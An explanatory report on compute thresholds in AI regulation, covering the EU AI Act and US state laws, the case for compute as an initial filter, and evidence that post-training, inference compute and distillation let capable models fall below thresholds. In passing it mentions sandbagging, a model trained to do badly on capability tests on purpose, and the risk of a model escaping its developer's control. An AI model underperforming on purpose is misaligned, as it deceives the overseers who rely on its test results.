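# Monitoring AI models after release, and the limits of training-compute thresholds

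## Training compute, legal thresholds and release

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little as it works through training data. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write text and software, answer questions and operate other programs. Since 2023 the European Union, the United States government and three American states have made rules for the most powerful of these models, and all of them used the amount of calculation that goes into training to decide which models to cover. A developer knows that amount, at least roughly, before anyone outside the company has used the model. But much of what can go wrong depends on what happens later, including who uses the model, what they use it for, and which tools they connect to it.

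### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 processor. At its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, one A100 completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. It would take about 53,000 A100s running at that speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, a threshold used in EU law, in the same week.

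For many language models there is a shortcut, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out for developers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6PD, where C is training compute in operations, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model first runs forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter.

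Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under half the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold with a model of the same size.

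Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can take more compute to train than a bigger one. The Commission's worked examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula applies to "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the full parameter count would overestimate their compute.

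A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One image generator in the Commission's examples took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. Running at half their peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, the chips would have performed about 10^23 FLOP. Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%. That margin matters only for models close to a threshold. Llama's figure would be well above 10^25 FLOP even if it were 30% lower.

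EU law counts cumulative training computation, including post-training (everything after the first stage of learning from text) and the generation of artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation for all 100. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments that informed only the researchers, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (a technique called distillation). The American state laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

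Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that post-training compute should not count toward a threshold, because it was usually small and measuring it again after every round of fine-tuning was impractical. They put it at around 1% of pre-training compute in most cases, and the highest share they knew of for a large model was 14%. They also reported that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Post-training can therefore make a model much more capable even when it adds little to the compute total.

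### The laws that use a threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced one for the United States in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act and three US state laws have been enacted.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
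|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Notice to the federal government of training under way or planned; reports on the security of the model's parameters and on attack tests | Signed October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk"; notice to the Commission; model evaluations, risk mitigation, cybersecurity and incident reports | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
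| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model and incident reports; above $500 million in yearly revenue, also a public safety framework | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Much as in California; above $500 million, also a disclosure statement to the state and a share of its costs | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
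| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Much as in New York; above $500 million, also a yearly outside audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The company that puts the model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, may try to show that the model falls short of that definition. The provider carries the burden of proof, and the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that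 a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can also move the threshold to keep up with better hardware or with rising algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute produces. As of April 2026, it had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had asked for an update and tens of models were about to pass 10^25, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

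The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three US states with laws of this kind. California was first, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

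The three state laws define a frontier model by the amount of compute used to train it, whereas in everyday speech the term means one of the most capable models of its time. Neither New York's act nor Illinois's has a procedure like the EU's for arguing that a model above the threshold is not highly capable. The state laws therefore cover a mediocre model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not a very capable one trained with 9 × 10^25.

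The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also separates frontier developers by revenue. All of them must publish basic facts with a new model, such as its intended uses and the restrictions on them. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish summaries of their assessments of "catastrophic risk", and must publish and follow a framework for managing it. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human supervision, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Llama 3.1 creates no duties under these laws because it is below the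 10^26 compute threshold, even though Meta's revenue is far above $500 million.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models were above the American threshold in 2026 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that its threshold might not cover every dangerous model, since models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation.

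### The life of a model

Development begins with pre-training, a long run in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, such as a program that passes its tests. The laws count the compute used in both stages. In the EU, developers can have to report a model before it exists. They reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training begins and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the legal threshold.

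Testing overlaps with the end of training. The developer, and sometimes an outside group, measures what the model can do and tries to provoke dangerous behaviour. Often the company's own staff then use the model before its release, or without any release, which is called internal deployment. Laws differ in how they treat this use. New York's amended act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, whereas the version that the New York State Senate published in 2025 also covered a developer's own use. The amended act still requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that companies in Europe cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

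Release means making the model available outside the company that built it. The developer may offer it through an app, or through a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send it requests. Either way, the model stays on servers that the developer controls or rents. The developer may instead publish the model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama. This makes it an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter.

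A model keeps changing after release. Some updates involve more training, which adds to the model's compute total because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the life of one model. It expects companies below the threshold to keep tracking their total. A developer can also give a model new standing instructions, a web browser or access to a company's files without any training, which adds nothing to the total.

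Other companies build the model into their own products, such as a customer-service assistant or a tool for lawyers. The New York and Illinois acts define a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so a company that only builds on another's model is not a frontier developer. In the EU, a company that modifies another's model heavily enough can itself become a provider.

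Using a model does not add to its training compute either. Running a trained model takes inference compute, about two operations per parameter for each token, because it needs only the forward step. Once users had put about 47 trillion tokens through Llama 3.1 405B, running it would have taken as much computation as Meta used to train it. Its training compute would still be 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and its legal position would be unchanged.

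Overseers can also learn about a model through evaluation, post-deployment monitoring and reporting. Evaluation means testing a model, mostly before release, under conditions the tester chooses. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analyzing evidence on how a model behaves once it is in use, how people use it and how it affects them. Reporting means giving specified information to an authority or the public, for example after an incident (an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it).

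Existing laws combine the compute threshold with duties to evaluate and report, which apply once a company crosses it. Heim and Koessler defend the threshold in this role, as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look. But the filter also determines which models nobody is obliged to look at later. Because a developer has almost entirely settled the compute figure before release, it is unclear how much an overseer can infer from it about what happens afterward.

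## The case for using training compute to decide which models are regulated

An AI regulator cannot test every model, and most models could not cause large-scale harm. It needs a way to choose which ones to examine, preferably before anyone is using them. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the most suitable measure for this, though in the same paper they called it a "very crude proxy" for risk. These claims are compatible because they propose using compute only to choose which models to examine.

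### Six properties of training compute

Training compute gives regulators some indication of a model's risk. Researchers have found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers add compute, and they call these regularities scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable at practical tasks, such as arithmetic or programming. More capable models tend to pose greater risk, since they can help a criminal more, can do more damage if they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and will probably have more people relying on them.

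Capabilities can improve unevenly as loss falls. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2024) describes how early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, until scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers, but for many purposes only a correct answer is useful. These jumps make it harder to predict a model's capabilities from its training compute. They also give regulators a reason to scrutinize most closely the models trained with more compute than any before them, because those models are the most likely to have capabilities that nobody has seen yet.

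The other five properties are practical. Counting operations is easy and gives a single number that can be compared from year to year, whereas benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) go out of date. Thresholds are also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute without changing methods ends up with a weaker model. Better methods do need less compute for the same result, but Heim and Koessler regard that as natural progress rather than evasion. The distinction matters little to a regulator, since a capable model below the threshold gets equally little scrutiny whether it got there through better methods or deliberate evasion.

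Developers also know early how much compute a model will need. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so a company works out the compute before it commits the money. The law can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a threshold could trigger an audit or a risk assessment before the run begins.

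Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. Cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour, so they could estimate a customer's total compute from billing records without seeing the model's design or training data. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found several gaps in this method. A developer could split a run among several cloud companies or belong to the same company as its cloud provider, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

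Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million and for a 10^25 run about $7 million, assuming a low rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Few start-ups or university laboratories spend that much. But by one estimate they cite, the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost less than $9 million after six and a half years.

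### The threshold as an initial filter

Heim and Koessler's central qualification is that a measure as crude as training compute should trigger only duties that are cheap and easy to undo. Expensive or lasting duties should wait for better evidence. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold should therefore have to notify the authorities, test the model and assess its risks. Comparing the test results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability fixed in advance, then helps to determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions, such as securing the model's parameters, can start straight away, but the developer should be able to drop them if the tests find nothing to worry about.

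Other regulators use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and does a more thorough study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess the risks they pose to society once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends using training compute as a filter, "if training compute thresholds are used at all", but objects that it leaves out how companies distribute a model and how the economy takes it up.

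A compute threshold can work as a filter even if some models above it are harmless, because crossing it means only that someone should check the model. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and it turns out to be mediocre. Under the EU's AI Act, the company must notify the Commission and evaluate the model, and it can then use the evaluation to argue that the presumption of systemic risk should not apply. If the Commission agrees, the mistake is corrected, though the company has lost some time and money.

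This answer works only if the law lets developers get a model exempted, or at least imposes light duties. The EU's exemption is narrower than Heim and Koessler took it to be in 2024. They described providers getting an exemption by showing that a model poses no systemic risk, but under the Commission's guidelines the decision depends on the model's capabilities, and safeguards don't count. New York and Illinois offer no exemption, but they mostly require disclosure, which is a light enough duty to base on a crude measure like training compute. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, which suits such a measure less well because a large developer can't avoid the audit by showing that its model is mediocre.

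Nobody has to test models below the compute threshold, so no required test will catch a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. Its users reversed its goal from avoiding poisonous molecules to finding them. In less than six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including some known biochemical agents.

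Specialised biological tools of this kind generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Executive Order 14110 tried to cover some of them with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether that made sense, because researchers know less about scaling laws in biology, data quality matters more there, and the threshold would cover a great many developers.

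Defenders have two replies to the objection that dangerous models can fall below the threshold, but neither fully answers it. Heim and Koessler stress that most AI law should not depend on compute, so rules on hiring, education, copyright, privacy and liability would still apply to small models. Erben and colleagues point out that the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are great enough. But the Commission first has to learn that the model exists. The evidence would come from the duties to evaluate a model and report serious incidents, which begin only once the law classes the model as a systemic risk.

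### The legal argument

Pistillo and colleagues, writing in a law journal, add reasons that concern how rules work more than how models work. One is that a duty based on training compute can apply while a model is still being planned, whereas a duty based on what the model can do cannot apply until there is a model to test. By then, the company has spent its money and has something worth stealing. The EU's AI Act uses compute this way when it requires a developer to notify the Commission of a model it has not yet trained.

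Supporters also argue that a compute threshold makes it clearer whether the law applies. Two evaluators can test the same model with different methods and reach different conclusions, and a small difference could decide whether the model is regulated. A count of operations is harder to dispute. A company can work out whether the law will apply before it spends anything, and a regulator can check the answer afterwards.

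The code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in October 2023 addresses "organizations developing the most advanced AI systems", a phrase so vague that a company may not know whether it is included. A compute threshold would settle the matter, but in 2024 there was no standard method for counting compute, which Pistillo and colleagues admitted could invite creative accounting. The European Commission's guidelines have since partly addressed this problem in the EU by setting out methods and a margin of error.

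Compute could matter in court even where no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, a court may ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a very large training run could indicate that the developer should have expected a powerful model and attempts to misuse or steal it. If the developer had publicly promised to secure its models, a court might also consider the compute when deciding how much security the promise required. These suggestions about how judges might reason are less certain than the argument about statutes.

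### Measures closer to risk

A law could use capability instead of training compute if capability is closer to risk. Heim and Koessler compared eleven possible measures and ranked training compute far from the best guide to risk, but it scored well on everything else. The table gives their ratings for seven of the eleven. They called the ranking a first pass, and it reflects their judgement rather than measurements.

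| Measure | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |
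| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Harm that has occurred | High | Low | Medium | No |

Risk estimates try to measure directly what the law is meant to reduce, the likelihood and severity of harm from a model. But AI has little history to estimate from and can go wrong in very many ways, so the estimates depend on expert judgement and may miss important scenarios. They also take so much work that a regulator could hardly commission one for every model just to decide which to examine more closely.

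Capability tests come too late to set duties for the training run, and they cannot reliably show that a model lacks an ability. A model may fail a task only because the tester phrased it badly. A developer can also choose favorable tests or train a model to do badly on purpose (sandbagging). Checking test results requires far more access to the model than checking a compute figure. Pistillo and colleagues add that tests for help with biological weapons need rare expertise and involve information that governments keep secret. Expensive tests would also burden the small developers that a compute threshold is supposed to exempt.

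This case for compute thresholds is compatible with testing the models that cross them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that compute, capability and risk thresholds are not substitutes, because each has its own function.

Parameter counts, by contrast, are easy to obtain but are a weak indicator of capability. Models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token can have a very high count without necessarily being more capable. Developers can also prune parameters from a finished model without necessarily making it less capable. The formula for training compute already includes the parameter count as one of its two factors.

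Effective compute is meant to account for more efficient methods. If a developer spends 10^25 FLOP using methods four times as efficient as some reference, the effective compute is 4 × 10^25. Using this measure would address the problem that a fixed threshold becomes outdated as models need less compute. But researchers do not agree on which performance test to use to measure the efficiency gain, or at what stage to apply it, and publishing the figure could expose a company's trade secrets. Heim and Koessler called the idea highly promising but advised regulators not to use it yet. Erben and colleagues later considered a threshold in dollars and saw little advantage in it. Regulators would first have to decide which costs to include, then keep adjusting the threshold as chips became cheaper.

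The number of users is a good guide to accidents and, to some extent, to misuse, but it doesn't help with a model that someone steals before release. Harm is the surest sign of risk, but it may be irreversible by the time a regulator can count it. The main objection to both measures is that they come too late to serve as a first filter. That objection is much weaker once a model is in use. Heim and Koessler accept this and suggest combining training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models.

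### Concessions and revisions

Heim and Koessler do not quantify how crude a proxy compute is for risk, but error builds up across the three links in their chain. As an illustration, if each link were a linear relationship with a correlation of 0.8, and compute affected risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Risk also depends on factors that cannot be inferred from any property of the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with attacks and accidents.

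They also concede that any fixed threshold will go out of date, and that it is not obvious which way to move it. More efficient methods are a reason to lower it, because a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. But those methods and cheaper chips also bring more small developers over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Regulators might also raise it if tests showed that models just above it were safe, or if society became better at defending itself. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that legislatures let regulators change the threshold quickly and require periodic reviews. They cite a survey of US federal agencies, which were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval for doing so.

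In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and capability to weaken only gradually, if at all. By October 2025, Erben and colleagues reported that the link between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened. Their main example was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developer spent about 20% of its compute on post-training, compared with the previously usual 1% or so. They admitted they would probably not have predicted this a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes compute for reasoning training, a form of post-training, as growing about tenfold every three to five months. It warns that simply adding pre-training and post-training compute together could become a steadily worse guide to capability.

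Erben and colleagues kept the filter but changed much of it in their 2025 study, though they note that they do not necessarily agree with every claim in it. The study counts all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, whereas Heim and Koessler had wanted to count only pre-training. It recommends raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. It also proposes two reviews a year, with continuous assessment by experts. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so the threshold set at each review has to allow for a doubling before the next.

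Defenders of training-compute thresholds disagree about how to treat inference compute, the computation used to run models. Erben and colleagues leave it out because, they say, it is used downstream of the developers whom the threshold addresses. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", but want regulators to consider inference compute as well. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, keeps the threshold as a "pre-screen" but argues that it cannot govern what happens after training.

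The larger change in the 2025 study is to the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues now want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than track a fixed level of capability. This gives a regulator a manageable workload, but a model can drop out of scope because others have overtaken it, without having become any safer. Erben and colleagues accept that abilities which first appear in the largest models will later appear in cheaper ones below the threshold. They would rely mainly on other regulatory tools to deal with this, and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

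It also says that compute thresholds would become "ineffective as a preventive governance tool" if developers stopped training larger base models and kept improving existing ones through post-training that uses little compute. In 2025 Erben and colleagues saw no sign of that happening.

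## The case that training compute misses capable models

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) was the first full case against compute thresholds. Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the AI company Cohere's research lab, and published the essay two months after Heim and Koessler's defence. She called the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and argued that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical ways to regulate AI computing, quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

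Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a companion primer for policymakers, objects first that training compute does not determine a model's capabilities, and second that danger depends not only on capabilities but also on the training data, the safeguards and the setting in which people use the model. Heim and Koessler had already conceded much of the second point. The first is more damaging to their proposal, because an initial filter fails at its only purpose if it misses capable models.

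The primer draws some of its evidence from history. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that could pick out cats in images, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two processors and four graphics chips. The primer also lists small language models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters against Falcon with 180 billion. These size comparisons exaggerate the difference in compute, because training compute also depends on the amount of training text, and developers often train small models on far more of it. Falcon was also the older model, so its defeat shows that methods improved but doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

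Later evidence has weakened some of the primer's claims. It stated that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, but by the end of 2024 about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to a count that Pistillo and Villalobos cite. It also pointed to studies in which performance fell as compute rose, but developers have not acted as if this were common. Our World in Data, a research publisher that charts Epoch AI's database, reported in December 2026 that the compute used to train notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

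The primer's main prediction was that more and more models well below a threshold would outperform models above it. This prediction has held up much better, for several distinct reasons.

### Better algorithms and data

The simplest reason is that developers learn to get more from each operation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical model that puts many benchmarks on one scale, so that they could compare models that never took the same tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C₀ operations today, then after t years it needs:

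C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 10^25 after about 15 months. From then on, developers could match a model that the American state laws only just cover while staying below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Our World in Data reports that Epoch AI's highest training-compute estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, a developer could match GPT-6 Astra with 10^26 operations by about the end of 2027, and with 10^25 by the spring of 2029.

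How fast this happens depends heavily on how quickly training becomes more efficient, which is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this directly on small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes 3.7 times. This supports the primer's claim that data quality matters in its own right. But if the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or only about 1.9-fold a year.

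| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year, starting from 10^26 | Time until the need falls to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 5.3 × 10^25 | about 3 years 8 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | about 2 years 1 month |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 1 year 3 months |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1 year |

The two estimates measure different things. Patel and Han looked only at pre-training, with public methods, at a ten-millionth of the compute in the American threshold. Some methods help only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a model design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the alternative at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Small experiments would miss most of that gain. For the same reason, the sixfold figure probably overstates how quickly frontier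 abilities come within reach of a university or a start-up with a small budget. It is a better guide to very large runs of 10^25 FLOP, the range in which the legal thresholds lie.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Algorithmic efficiency changes how much a whole training run achieves. Reinforcement learning also breaks the link between training compute and capability, because it makes some operations count for much more than others. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had further training in reasoning and works through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the added training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of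 extra pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

This comparison has weaknesses, some of which Epoch AI acknowledges. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and the compute figures are guesses. o1-high also uses more computation on each answer, so training did not produce the whole gain. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero provides clearer evidence because its before and after scores come from a single training run. It scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model.

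Measurements that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 also support this case. They include pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before any reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and its successor o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the figures, adds that GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had identical losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

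These are losses rather than operation counts, so they do not show directly how much compute each model took. They do show that a developer can make a much more capable model without a better base model. The timing of recent progress is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration began roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning, though other changes in those years may also have contributed.

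Reinforcement learning raised a DeepSeek model's score on a hard test sevenfold. Early in 2025, such gains were still easy to underestimate. Pistillo and Villalobos reported that fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original training compute raised performance by only about 2%, and they described it as mostly adjusting abilities a model already has. Their examples were models trained to follow instructions and one fine-tuned on mathematics, whereas DeepSeek spent a comparable share of compute on reinforcement learning.

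The laws now count post-training compute, but they weigh every operation equally. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 8% of that amount for post-training. The total is about 9.7 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold, whether the post-training made the model more polite or far better at mathematics. If post-training grows until it makes up most of the total, as Epoch AI expects it may, the count will include that growth. But lawmakers chose the threshold by looking at models from the pre-training era, so it would then correspond to a different, and probably higher, level of ability.

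### Longer runs after training

A finished model can also do more if its user lets it work for longer. Most tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, stop after a fixed number of tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, raised this limit step by step and measured how the scores changed.

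The clearest results come from hacking tasks. AISI measured each model's "80% time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens. One simulated network would take an expert about 20 hours to get through, and no model did so with fewer than 30 million tokens.

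The effect extends beyond hacking. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering by about 25%, and a smaller increase improved performance on a set of hard academic questions by about 22%. Extra tokens did not improve performance on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it fails.

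Using a model on a single task takes very little computation compared with training it. A dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8.1 × 10^11 operations per token, so 50 million tokens take about 4 × 10^19 operations, roughly a millionth of what Meta used to train it. Adding the inference compute for a single task to the training total would therefore barely change it, even when that inference compute makes a large difference to what the model can do.

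Newer models also gain more than older ones from a higher token limit. AISI found that the recent trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper when it allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. Defenders of compute thresholds want to use them to pick out models for testing, but this finding is a problem for the testing as well as the threshold, because a test with a tight token limit can make a dangerous model look safe.

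Within limits, inference compute can also substitute for training compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the two roughly interchangeable for hard reasoning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute usually allows a model to reach the same performance with about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and programming, the reduction in training compute can reach 1,000 to 10,000 times, but this takes 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 FLOP in one that makes repeated attempts.

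Replacing training compute with inference means paying for extra inference on every task, which limits who would want to do it. Suppose a developer cuts a training run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to a hundredth of its size, and each task then takes 1,000 times as much inference. If a task originally took 8 × 10^15 FLOP, about 10,000 tokens for a model of Llama's size, the extra inference would cancel the saving after about 4.6 million tasks. A popular product would pass that number quickly, so its developer has good reason to train a stronger model instead. Someone who wants to attack one valuable target may need only a few tasks, and so could still benefit from using less training and more inference.

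Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which connects an ordinary Claude model to programming tools and databases and makes it far better at programming with no added training.

### Distillation and reuse

Developers can also start from what an earlier model has learned, for example by distilling a large "teacher" model into a smaller "student". Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. If DistilBERT's ratio held at the frontier, which nobody has shown, training the student of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every threshold for the most powerful models.

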